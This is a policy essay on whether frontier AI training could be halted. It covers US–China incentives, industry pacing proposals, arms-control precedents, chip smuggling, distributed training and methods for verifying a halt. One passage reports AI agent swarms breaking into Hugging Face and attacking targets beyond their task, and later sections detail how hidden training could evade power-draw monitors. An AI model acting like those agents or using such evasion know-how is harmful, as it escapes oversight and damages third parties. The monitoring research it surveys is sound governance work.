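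The first table turns into the second for someone who believes that a catastrophe would hit both countries, regardless of who caused it, and that the risk is substantial even when only one country continues. Continuing alone scores 10 minus the risk in percentage points, so if the rival halts, halting too is better only if that risk is above 5 percent. These numbers are invented, and the threshold would be 0.5 percent if a catastrophe subtracted 1,000 points instead of 100. But they show why people who agree about China can disagree about a halt. At 100 points, Yann LeCun's risk estimate of less than 0.01 percent would give something very close to the first table. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent would give the second or, at the higher end, could make halting worthwhile even if the rival continued.

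For risks in between, the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by cheating whatever the other does. If the risk is 3 percent when one country continues and 4 percent when both do, each country scores 2 in a race and 5 in a joint halt, so both would prefer the halt. But a country that cheated while the other halted would score 7. An agreement therefore needs inspections and penalties that remove the gain from cheating, because trust is not enough.

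The two governments may also estimate the risk differently. If A thinks its own companies are careful and would run only a 2 percent risk by continuing alone, it would expect to score 8 by continuing while B halts. It would therefore refuse a joint halt even if it thought B's companies were reckless. Amodei takes a similar view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes that AI can be built safely and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe development was impossible.

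Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, challenges people who accept that the risk is real but reject any restraint. If humanity's survival required a major slowdown, he writes, their position would amount to "our plan is to die". Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity. He wants governments to have the option of restraint ready in case the evidence of danger grows stronger, but he also lists losing ground to authoritarian regimes among the ways restraint could do harm.

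### How quickly would a halt use up the lead?

In both tables, a country that halts alone loses the race at once. In reality, a leading country would take some time to lose its lead. *How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting group, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months. But the group thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted.

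If the United States halted frontier training, China would take longer to catch up than the current American lead, because Chinese developers rely partly on distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. During a halt, they would have less to copy or steal and would have to make more of the progress themselves. The United States could resume training if China got close to overtaking it.

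Espionage gives the group another reason to slow down. American companies cannot yet keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, so if they raced to build AI with superhuman abilities, China might steal it almost immediately. Companies that improved their security while holding back capabilities could end up with a larger lead when it mattered most. This seems a good answer to the claim that speed always helps the leading country, since a rival that can easily steal a developer's weights also benefits from its research.

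The group gives illustrative figures for how much the extra time might reduce the risk of an AI takeover. Racing at full speed from AI that fully automates coding to AI that outperforms top human experts at nearly everything might carry a 75 percent chance that AI irreversibly takes over. Slowing down under strict risk assessments, while still staying ahead of China, might reduce that to about 40 percent. These figures will not persuade readers who put the danger at 1 percent, but for those who accept them, a slowdown by the United States alone is worthwhile even without an agreement.

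The one-year estimate is uncertain. The group worked on these proposals for less than a week and calls them tentative. The figure depends on how much of China's progress comes from American models, and Chinese companies that lost access to those models would have a strong incentive to develop their own methods. The plan to resume in time also assumes that American intelligence agencies could track Chinese laboratories' progress, including on unreleased models. The estimate applies only to a unilateral halt. The group thinks an international agreement could provide several years, and possibly decades.

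### Calls to slow down from inside the industry

In July 2026 staff at frontier AI companies argued for such an agreement in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The 1,386 signatories warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that capabilities could then advance faster than anyone's ability to control the systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

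The signatories accepted part of the race argument, writing that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They concluded that companies and countries have to slow down together. Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, commented that the plan would work only internationally and that a bad version could make things worse. The signatories asked for the means to slow down, which they say the world lacks, rather than for a halt.

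Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. He described a swarm of agents attacking targets unrelated to their task and sacrificing themselves for the group's success. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm that behaved as badly could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That would be a national security disaster caused by an American company's product, and a lead over China would not prevent it.

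Amodei's plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to do this regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Amodei thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Supporters of a halt can cite his account of the risk but not his plan, because he says pacing "does not mean halting model training".

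The plan drew criticism for its source as well as its content. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is winning the race it proposes to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. He does not think the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Anthropic's interest in the outcome doesn't make its argument wrong, and two of its main competitors, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, responded favourably. But a limit on everyone's speed tends to keep the leader in front, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

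In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for industry-wide limits (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). He suggested measuring them by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. On 30 November, Altman and Brockman followed with OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want laboratories to agree on "evolving limits" to how far AI may surpass people, and to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold.

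Altman and Brockman still call it imperative to build smarter AI, and they acknowledge that countries increasingly see the most capable systems as vital to their security. In a commentary on the proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) reads it as an elaborate way of saying that there are no limits. That is a fair worry about limits that change with the technology. The condition about safeguards is stronger, because a developer that could not meet it would have to stop at the threshold until it could. This would in effect be a halt with a trigger agreed in advance, and it would be easier to accept if Chinese developers had to follow the same rule.

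### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials responded to Amodei's essay by calling the slowdown proposals "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reported. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition would disrupt global AI governance and serve nobody's interests.

Amodei wants to cooperate with China on safety while keeping the American lead and the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (2026), a letter in The Straits Times from a freelance policy adviser, argues that China can hardly be expected to negotiate after the hostile descriptions in Amodei's essay. The writer cites a study in which negative portrayals of an adversary made the public less willing to cooperate with it against a common threat. The study did not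 test political leaders, so it is only indirect evidence about negotiations.

China also has a material objection to a joint halt, much like Karpf's complaint about Anthropic, because it would keep the United States in first place. Suppose that a joint halt were worth only 3 points in the second table to the country behind. That country would still prefer a joint halt to continuing alone, which scores 2, but it would need to be 80 percent sure of its rival's compliance, up from 57 percent. Export controls probably make a joint halt even less attractive to China. American negotiators who want a halt may therefore have to offer something in return, such as access to chips for uses other than frontier training, which would be politically difficult in Washington.

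Chinese writers close to power take the danger seriously. On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of slipping human constraints, and that in an intelligence explosion AI might develop goals at odds with human expectations and even threaten human survival. It adds that no single country could manage such risks through its own controls.

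This weakens the assumption that China would never consider restraint, but Qing Yuan does not propose stopping frontier training. The essay calls for governments to set safety red lines while leaving industry room to experiment. It also blames "certain countries" for stretching the idea of national security, repeatedly imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs. To build trust, it recommends cooperating first on less sensitive work, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. It says distrust has made cooperation difficult in areas including military AI and joint risk assessment.

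In September the White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline would help each side learn of an accident quickly, but it would not let either check what the other was training.

### Inspections between enemies

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to much more than that while each had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at the other. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, let each side inspect the other's missile bases at short notice. American monitors were stationed outside a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, to check what left it. With a few exceptions, each side also had to leave the radio signals from its missile tests unencrypted and share the recordings.

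New START, a nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011 and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could choose a deployed missile and count the warheads on it. The two countries carried out 328 inspections before the pandemic interrupted them in 2020, and the inspections never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, a year into its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

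These treaties are good evidence that rivals sometimes accept intrusive checks on the technology they most want to protect. Inspections gave each government a reason to believe that the other was complying, even if the two disliked each other. The countries in the second table lack such a reason. Inspections can also help with a prisoner's dilemma, because a side that expects to be caught early has less to gain from cheating.

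The comparison with AI is weaker in other respects. The United States and the Soviet Union had roughly equal arsenals, so neither had to accept being permanently behind. The treaties limited missiles but left each side able to destroy the other, so a few hidden missiles would have changed little, whereas one hidden training run might produce a decisive advantage. Each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, but satellites cannot show what a chip is computing, and whether inspectors could find out is a separate technical question.

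Timing may be the hardest problem. The START talks began in 1982 and took nine years, including a break of more than a year after the Soviet side walked out. Even if the AI Futures Project is right that China would need a year to catch up, a year is too little time to negotiate an agreement if talks begin only after American companies have stopped.

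## Can AI training move out of a government's reach?

If the United States halted frontier training, a company determined to continue would look for another country to train in. It would have to bring everything a training run uses or find it there. Some of these resources can be moved abroad in minutes, but others take years to replace.

| Input | Rough time to move | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
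| Weights (about 1 terabyte) | 13 minutes at 10 Gbit/s | Company security, export law |
| Code and methods | Minutes | Secrecy |
| Researchers | Weeks to months | Visas, families, legal risk |
| Rented computing abroad | Days for a small cluster, months or more for a huge one | Little spare capacity |
| Chips | Weeks to ship, months to install | Export licences, finding a site |
| Data centre and power supply | Many months to several years | Construction, grid connections |

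The weights are the easiest to move. A terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10 Gbit/s connection. The 15.6 trillion tokens of training data behind Llama 3.1 come to roughly 60 terabytes of text, which would take about 14 hours. Some weights may not need to move at all, because large American developers already serve customers from data centres in other countries, and these hold copies of the weights.

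American export law does little to prevent such transfers. The Biden administration imposed export controls on the weights of some advanced models in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced four months later that it would not enforce the rule. The Commerce Department formally repealed the controls in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The department could still restrict a single company's weights by letter, as it did with Anthropic in June, but the letter would have to arrive before the weights left the country.

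Researchers who move abroad also take their knowledge of training methods with them. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI. They could leave within weeks if another country offered visas, but a government can make leaving less useful. Since October 2022, American citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help certain Chinese factories make advanced chips, even if they live in China. Congress could write a similar rule for frontier training. It could also forbid American companies to train frontier models anywhere in the world, so a company would have to become foreign-owned to escape the ban.

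Chips are easier to move abroad than the data centres that house them are to replace. A cluster of 100,000 H100s consists of 12,500 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each. Without racks and cabling, that is some 1,600 tonnes, or perhaps 15 flights by a large cargo plane. The servers then need a building with cooling and about 140 megawatts of power. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI set up its first large cluster in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days, which was remarkably fast, but it started with an empty factory and brought in portable gas turbines. Most large data centres take a year or more to build, and a new grid connection can take longer still. Rigs could leave the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 because other countries had wells for them to drill, but hardly any country has an empty, finished data centre with 140 megawatts of power.

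Renting chips abroad would avoid the construction work, but very large clusters would still be scarce. The biggest cloud companies are also American, so the US government could order them not to rent to the company. A company could therefore move its files and many of its staff abroad before a halt took effect, but then have to wait a year or more for enough computing power to resume training.

### Splitting one run between several places

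A company might not need one enormous site if it could spread a training run over many smaller ones. This approach, called distributed training, is difficult because ordinary training needs very fast connections between chips.

In ordinary training, groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and work on different pieces of text. After every step, they average the changes they have calculated for the weights, so all the copies stay identical. On 10,000 H100s, each step in training Llama 3.1 would take about 10 seconds. Its 405 billion weights take up two bytes each, so each copy has about 810 gigabytes of changes to share. Thousands of fast cables can handle this inside a data centre. But if the chips were in two clusters joined by a single 10 Gbit/s link, each exchange would take about 11 minutes, and the chips would be idle more than 98 percent of the time.

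In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), a method that makes the exchanges much less frequent. Each cluster trains its own copy of the model for perhaps 500 steps and then shares only the total change. In the same example, the chips would work for 81 minutes and then wait 11, so they would be busy 88 percent of the time. Later versions compress the changes or send them while training continues.

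The copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model worse. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026) tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, using connections about as slow as a household's. When eight groups of chips shared their changes every 100 steps at 100 megabits per second, the chips were busy only 36 percent of the time. Sharing every 1,000 steps raised that to 85 percent but made the model much worse, increasing its perplexity from 18.65 to 28.17 (lower is better).

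Public training runs over the internet have grown quickly but are still small. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using up to 112 H100s on three continents. The chips were busy about 83 percent of the time. Covenant-72B, one of the largest such runs, finished in March 2026. Participants supplied their own chips and trained a model with 72 billion weights on about 1.1 trillion tokens. It scored about as well as a similar-sized model that Meta trained in 2023. The run used about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about one-eightieth of what Llama 3.1 took in 2024. Training over the internet seems to lower quality only modestly, so the main limit on these projects is how many chips they can gather.

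Frontier companies also split runs between sites, but they use large, publicly known data centres connected by private fibre. Google has trained its Gemini models across several data centres since 2023 and continues to develop the technique, most recently in Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026), *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. It does this to use electricity wherever it is available and to keep training when some chips fail, not to evade a halt. These benefits make the research hard to discourage, even though the proposal Barnett describes would restrict it.

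A secret distributed run would still need a lot of hardware. Training keeps about 16 bytes in memory for each weight, so under DiLoCo each site would need around 80 H100s to hold one copy of a model the size of Llama 3.1. A run of 10^26 FLOP would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days. At 80 chips per site, the operator would have to acquire all those chips and run 125 hidden sites for most of a year. Barnett suggests capping the memory of unmonitored clusters, which would make it harder to fit a large model at each site. Governments could also ask internet providers to look for the regular bursts of traffic that such a run produces, though a competent operator might disguise them.

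### How better methods wear down a compute limit

Algorithmic progress weakens a halt based on compute even if no chip crosses a border. If it cuts the compute needed by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^26 ÷ *r*^*t* after *t* years. The estimates of *r* in Barnett range from 3 to 60.

| Years from now | At 3× a year | At 60× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
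| 2 | 1 × 10^25 FLOP | 3 × 10^22 FLOP |
| 3 | 4 × 10^24 FLOP | 5 × 10^20 FLOP |

After three years at the low rate, 1,000 H100s could train the model in about three and a half months. A university or a medium-sized company could afford that many chips, but the purchase would still be visible. At the high rate, a single H100 could train the model in about two weeks, and no government could enforce a limit low enough to prevent that.

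The estimates are so far apart mainly because they measure different things. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, which found that the compute models needed to predict text equally well halved about every eight months. The high figure is Scher's 2025 estimate of how little compute later models needed to match earlier leading models' benchmark scores. That comparison also captures gains from better training data, the reward stage of training, and distillation from stronger models. It may also reflect developers tuning their models to the benchmarks.

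Some of the faster progress would stop during a halt because there would be no new, stronger models to distill, although the existing ones would remain available. Small developers may also benefit less than the averages imply. Scher cites research by Gundlach and colleagues showing that the gains from several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training, so a method that saves a lot of compute in a large run may not in a small one.

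The figure for three years at 60× is hard to believe. At the usual 20 or so tokens per weight, 5 × 10^20 FLOP is enough to train a model of about 2 billion weights, and that model would have to match one of today's best. The high rate may be reasonably accurate for the first year of catching up but not last for three. Even at the low rate, though, a government would have to cut its limit by a factor of 27 over three years to keep the same capability out of reach. Each cut would bring more companies and laboratories under the ban, including many that had never worked on frontier AI.

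### Missing chips and the Megaspeed affair

US efforts since 2022 to keep advanced AI chips out of China are a useful test of whether a government can control where chips go, and the results are mixed. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and reached a total of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Most of these allegations are unproven, and other cases may be undiscovered.

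The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore company with close ties to China. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, reports that Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. It rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, which was generally legal. In late 2025 Nvidia audited Megaspeed at the US government's request and could not find about 50,000 of the chips. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of them after visiting more warehouses. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

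In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to an affair with a Megaspeed executive whom the US government suspects of spying for China. He had resigned by 12 November, according to AP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns amid affair, national security concerns* (2026). The Commerce Department had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and the case later moved to the Justice Department. There were no public charges as of 1 December, and most of the story came from unnamed officials, according to Public Trust Tracker's *Commerce Department's Megaspeed export-control inquiry and its transfer to the Justice Department* (2026). The Commerce Department says it acted "strictly by the book".

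Even the disputed part of Megaspeed's stock would matter to a halt. If 50,000 missing chips were all H100s and were in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two months. But they would need about 70 megawatts of power, which is hard to hide. Grunewald notes another alleged case, in which a Bangkok firm received about $2.5 billion worth of servers. These would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred megawatts in total, so the servers were probably not all there.

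The Commerce Department issued a new rule within days of Huang's resignation. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called it the first policy response to the scandal. The department's export control bureau said the rule was meant to stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries (BIS, 2026). Unusually, the bureau also said that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule.

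Under the rule, which took effect on 19 November, a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. That is about 760 H100s, which would need more than a year to complete a 10^25 FLOP training run. Data centres already above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing access to future chips.

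The limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked" ones that share work as a unified whole, so one operator could not easily avoid it by dividing its chips between buildings. It is less clear how the limit would apply if a Chinese customer rented 700 chips from each of several unrelated operators and used DiLoCo to combine them. The operators might not know that they were part of the same run.

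The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, except for qualifying companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. This exception makes sense when the aim is to keep chips from China, but in a halt it would let an American developer send its chips to Malaysia without a licence. The exporter would still have to report the shipment. The US government would need to remove the exception before announcing a halt.

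### China's controls on companies that leave

Moving to Singapore did not put Manus, a Chinese developer of AI agents, beyond Beijing's reach. The company moved its headquarters and core staff there in summer 2025, and that December Meta agreed to buy it for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* ("No getting away: China's 'AI ban' shakes the world"), reports that Chinese agencies began investigating within two weeks of the announcement. They prohibited the sale in April 2026, and in August, eight months after the deal was made, Manus said it was independent again.

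On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Under the draft, a company would need permission to export the core technology of a large model if training it took at least 10^26 FLOP, if it had at least 2 trillion weights, or if it ranked among the world's ten most capable. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max have more than 2 trillion weights, according to Chan (2026) in *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*. The draft would ban the export of models trained on certain sensitive national data.

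Until the final list takes effect, the announcement by China's commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026), also requires companies to register before they sell restricted technology abroad, license it to a foreign user or pass into foreign control, even if the deal is already under way. Registration gives Beijing a record of which companies are trying to leave and what technology they would take with them.

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the controls don't cover ordinary use of a Chinese model through a website, app or programming interface, but installing a restricted model on computers abroad would count as an export. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported that the ministry would grant automatic licences for some lower-risk cases, such as a Chinese company running its model in its own overseas cloud. These rules are clearer than the ones Washington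 set in June, which left it uncertain whether using Anthropic's models counted as exporting them.

A country that wanted to halt AI training would need powers like those in China's proposal to prevent its companies from selling themselves to foreign buyers, although the proposal itself would not stop anyone from training. The proposal also shows the limits of such powers, because it exempts anything already public, including the published weights of Kimi K3 and Qwen.

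### Two attempts to stop intangible work

Governments have tried to restrain research and software before. In October 2014, after US government laboratories mishandled anthrax and bird flu samples, the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. The government also asked scientists with existing grants to pause voluntarily.

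The pause initially affected 21 projects, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) later exempted 10 of them. It ended in December 2017, when case-by-case review of risky experiments replaced it. The pause held for three years because most of the researchers depended on federal money. They also needed specialised laboratories, so they could not easily continue at home.

The pause led to disputes over which research it covered. In 2016 the NIH decided that it did not cover proposed experiments on bat coronaviruses, part of a project with collaborators in Wuhan, China. Scientists and politicians have argued about that decision since the COVID-19 pandemic. A ban on research that "advances frontier AI" would lead to many more disputes of this kind, because the same improvement in training methods can help both a medical model and a dangerous one.

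The pause is also a weaker precedent than it first appears, because it never made the experiments illegal. Privately funded and foreign laboratories could continue them. The US government had influence because it funded the research. Frontier AI companies pay for their own research, so the government could not stop them by withholding grants.

The export controls on encryption in the 1990s applied to private companies and are usually remembered as a failure. The United States treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP, which soon spread abroad over the internet. Prosecutors investigated him for three years and then dropped the case. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book, which people could legally export, and volunteers in Europe later scanned a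 newer printed version to rebuild the program. By 1999 researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products made outside the United States. The government gave up most of the controls in 2000.

Export controls on encryption did affect large companies for years. Netscape sold a strong version of its browser at home and a deliberately weak one abroad. A French student broke the weak version in eight days in 1995. Companies that had products to sell and executives who could be prosecuted generally obeyed the controls, even though any determined individual could get strong encryption. A halt to frontier training would be aimed mostly at companies of this kind.

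AI training is also harder to do in secret than encryption. Anyone with the PGP code and an ordinary computer could encrypt messages, but someone with a copy of OpenAI's training code would still need thousands of chips to use it for frontier training. Encryption is a closer match for running a finished model whose weights are already public, which takes only a few chips. It is also fairly close to research into better training methods, which often begins with small experiments.

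### Checking whether anyone is still doing the research

Better methods would make any compute limit less effective over time, so a long halt would probably have to restrict some research too. Scher, who like Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 28 ways governments might check that others were obeying such a restriction. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, could increase confidence in compliance but, as Scher acknowledges, are not really verification.

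The main difficulty is that early research can be done on little hardware. Scher cites a finding that about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 required no more computing power than a single server with eight H100s. No known method could find every such server. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually have to test them on bigger clusters, which inspectors are more likely to notice.

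One of the more promising proposals in the paper depends on governments monitoring all the large clusters. Inspectors could then review the code for each permitted training run and look for methods unknown before the halt. A secret team could still discover a better method on a few chips, but it could not use it on a monitored cluster without revealing it to inspectors. Automated tools could do most of the review, so companies would not have to show all their code to foreign inspectors. The check would not work on an unmonitored data centre.

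To find secret projects, Scher relies mostly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crimes 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Governments could offer similar rewards for reporting a hidden AI project, along with asylum for the informant's family. Inspectors could also interview researchers and, under an international agreement, search suspicious sites at short notice. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its members demand such inspections, but none ever has, which suggests that governments may be reluctant to accuse each other.

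Known AI companies would be easier to watch. Full-time inspectors could work inside them, as they have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Companies could register their research plans in advance, and several employees from different departments could regularly sign statements that no banned work was under way. The signed statements would be inexpensive, but they would not stop a company that was good at keeping secrets. Many of these measures would also be intrusive, and Scher warns that governments could misuse them to suppress legitimate research or political opponents.

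A restriction would discourage many people even if inspectors missed some violations, because most researchers and investors do not want to break the law. Scher guesses that work on frontier AI would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, though the paper calls this figure speculative. Who remained would also matter, since a government running a secret project could give a small team protection, money and chips.

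Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, and automating AI research would make it worse. A hidden project now needs skilled researchers as well as chips, and the sudden disappearance of well-known scientists might expose it. If AI systems learn to do most of the research themselves, a government could run such a project with very few people, leaving inspectors little to look for except the chips and the electricity they use.

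## Could halted chips be put to other work unnoticed?

A data centre looks the same from outside whether its chips are training new models or answering customers' questions. Before a halt, they do both. Under a halt like the one Barnett proposes, they would go on answering questions in the same building, with much the same electricity bill, so no passer-by would notice if a few thousand of them went back to training. A halt in a physical industry is easier to see. In 1942, anyone standing outside a Detroit car factory could tell whether it had obeyed the order to stop making cars, because tanks were coming out of the gate. An idle oil rig is just as easy to recognise.

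The same chips can do training and inference because both consist mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. In a training run, though, thousands of chips work in sync and stop every few seconds to exchange their changes to the weights. In inference, small groups of chips process separate customers' requests and exchange little with other groups. An inspector who cannot read the software has to look for signs of this difference in how the chips communicate.

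### What 5 percent of a cluster could do

Suppose a government has halted frontier training, and a developer with 100,000 H100s keeps 95,000 of them on permitted work. It secretly trains on the other 5,000. Each does about 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, and 180 days is about 1.56 × 10^7 seconds, so the hidden run would amount to

5,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 1.56 × 10^7 ≈ 3 × 10^25 FLOP

That is three times the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk, and about four-fifths of what Llama 3.1 took.

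The lower the limit on training, the smaller the diversion of chips that matters. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose banning training above 10^24 FLOP while letting existing models run in monitored data centres. They estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

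| Size of run | Days on 5,000 H100s | Share of 100,000 H100s needed to finish in 180 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP (limit in the draft agreement) | 6 | 0.16% |
| 4 × 10^24 (DeepSeek-R1) | 23 | 0.6% |
| 10^25 (EU threshold) | 58 | 1.6% |
| 10^26 (California's threshold) | 580 | 16% |

To enforce the 10^24 FLOP limit, an inspector would have to notice about 160 chips out of 100,000 being misused over 180 days. A 10^26 FLOP run would be much easier to catch because it would take 16,000 chips. But at a very large company, even a small percentage of the chips could be enough for a run that size. Five percent of a million H100s could do 3 × 10^26 FLOP in the same 180 days.

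A hidden project with 3 × 10^25 FLOP could produce a more capable model than Llama 3.1, which is old by the standards of December 2026, because it could start from the best existing weights. Training those weights further can add capability for much less compute than a new run. A limit on training therefore has to count the compute used in later rounds of training, as California's SB 53 does.

### Permitted work that still advances AI

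A developer could also make progress without breaking the limit. Under the draft agreement, training runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need approval. A server with eight H100s could finish a run of about that size in 36 days. Developers could therefore still run many small experiments, which is how many better training methods begin.

Reinforcement learning, the stage of training that uses rewards, is harder to classify. Most of its computing goes to generating attempts for software to grade, and chips doing this can look much like chips serving customers.

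The AI Futures Project suggests a simple form of domestic halt that would require companies to use their compute only to run inference for outside customers and to leave the rest idle. No company could then run frontier training. But the group points out that companies could still build up training data for use after the halt, and that their engineers would keep finding cheaper ways to run models. Customers' conversations are also valuable for training, because they record attempts at real tasks and often show whether the attempts worked. The group would forbid companies to train on that data or to buy data that other companies' AI had generated.

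Stockpiled attempts do not improve a model until somebody uses them to update its weights. This leak would therefore mostly reduce the time gained by a halt, because companies could catch up faster afterwards. Some of the stockpile would also become less useful, since reinforcement learning usually works best on attempts by the current version of the model.

Existing models can become more useful without further training. Barnett notes that a reasoning model can often do more if it runs for longer on each problem. If this made permitted models dangerous, governments would have to monitor inference as well. Monitoring might still be manageable if the dangerous uses needed a large cluster, which inspectors would already be watching.

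### Why a power meter does not settle it

Electricity is the obvious thing to measure, because every operation uses some of it and inspectors can control the meter. A chip's power draw is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead

The meter shows only the total power draw. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured the energy per operation on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip, and found that it varied by a factor of about 25, mainly with the precision of the numbers being multiplied. The same reading can therefore mean many operations that each use little energy or fewer that each use more.

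The researchers calculated how much computing could be hidden despite a given meter reading, as a share of what the machine could do at its declared precision. In the worst case it was 116 percent, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. The figure can exceed 100 percent because machines compute faster at a precision lower than the one declared. The 116 percent is a theoretical ceiling, but in a real test they hid 41 percent without using enough energy to arouse suspicion.

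An inspector who re-ran the declared work would know how much energy it should take. Under favourable assumptions, this knowledge lowered the ceiling to 34 percent. Further assumptions about the hidden work lowered it to 5.9 percent, which is still slightly more than the diversion in the example above.

The timing of a site's power draw is more informative than the total. The chips in a training run work in step, so the site's power rises while they calculate and falls while they exchange results, about once a second. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested software that looks for this rhythm in simulated readings. With five minutes of data and only two readings a second, it detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs, with a 1 percent false alarm rate. With the most effective disguise they tried, 13 percent of runs went undetected for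 a whole day. In a small experiment, though, that disguise nearly doubled the compute needed to train an equally good model.

Those results apply to a site devoted mainly to training. In the simulation, the hidden run drew 90 percent of the power going to AI work, and small training jobs that drew another 5 percent counted as normal background. The 5 percent diversion would be hard to distinguish from that background, so inspectors would need meters on smaller groups of chips. Other computing with a regular cycle can also set off the alarm. The researchers could not test their software on readings from a real facility because companies keep them private.

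*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) reports 97 percent accuracy in distinguishing training from inference and from non-AI work, in tests on a single Nvidia H200 with a probe that measured the chip's electric current. The regular weight updates during training were especially easy to recognise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, also used an H200, but recorded its supply current during permitted work and flagged anything that departed from those recordings. This monitor caught all 188 episodes of hidden training in a day of testing, typically within three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

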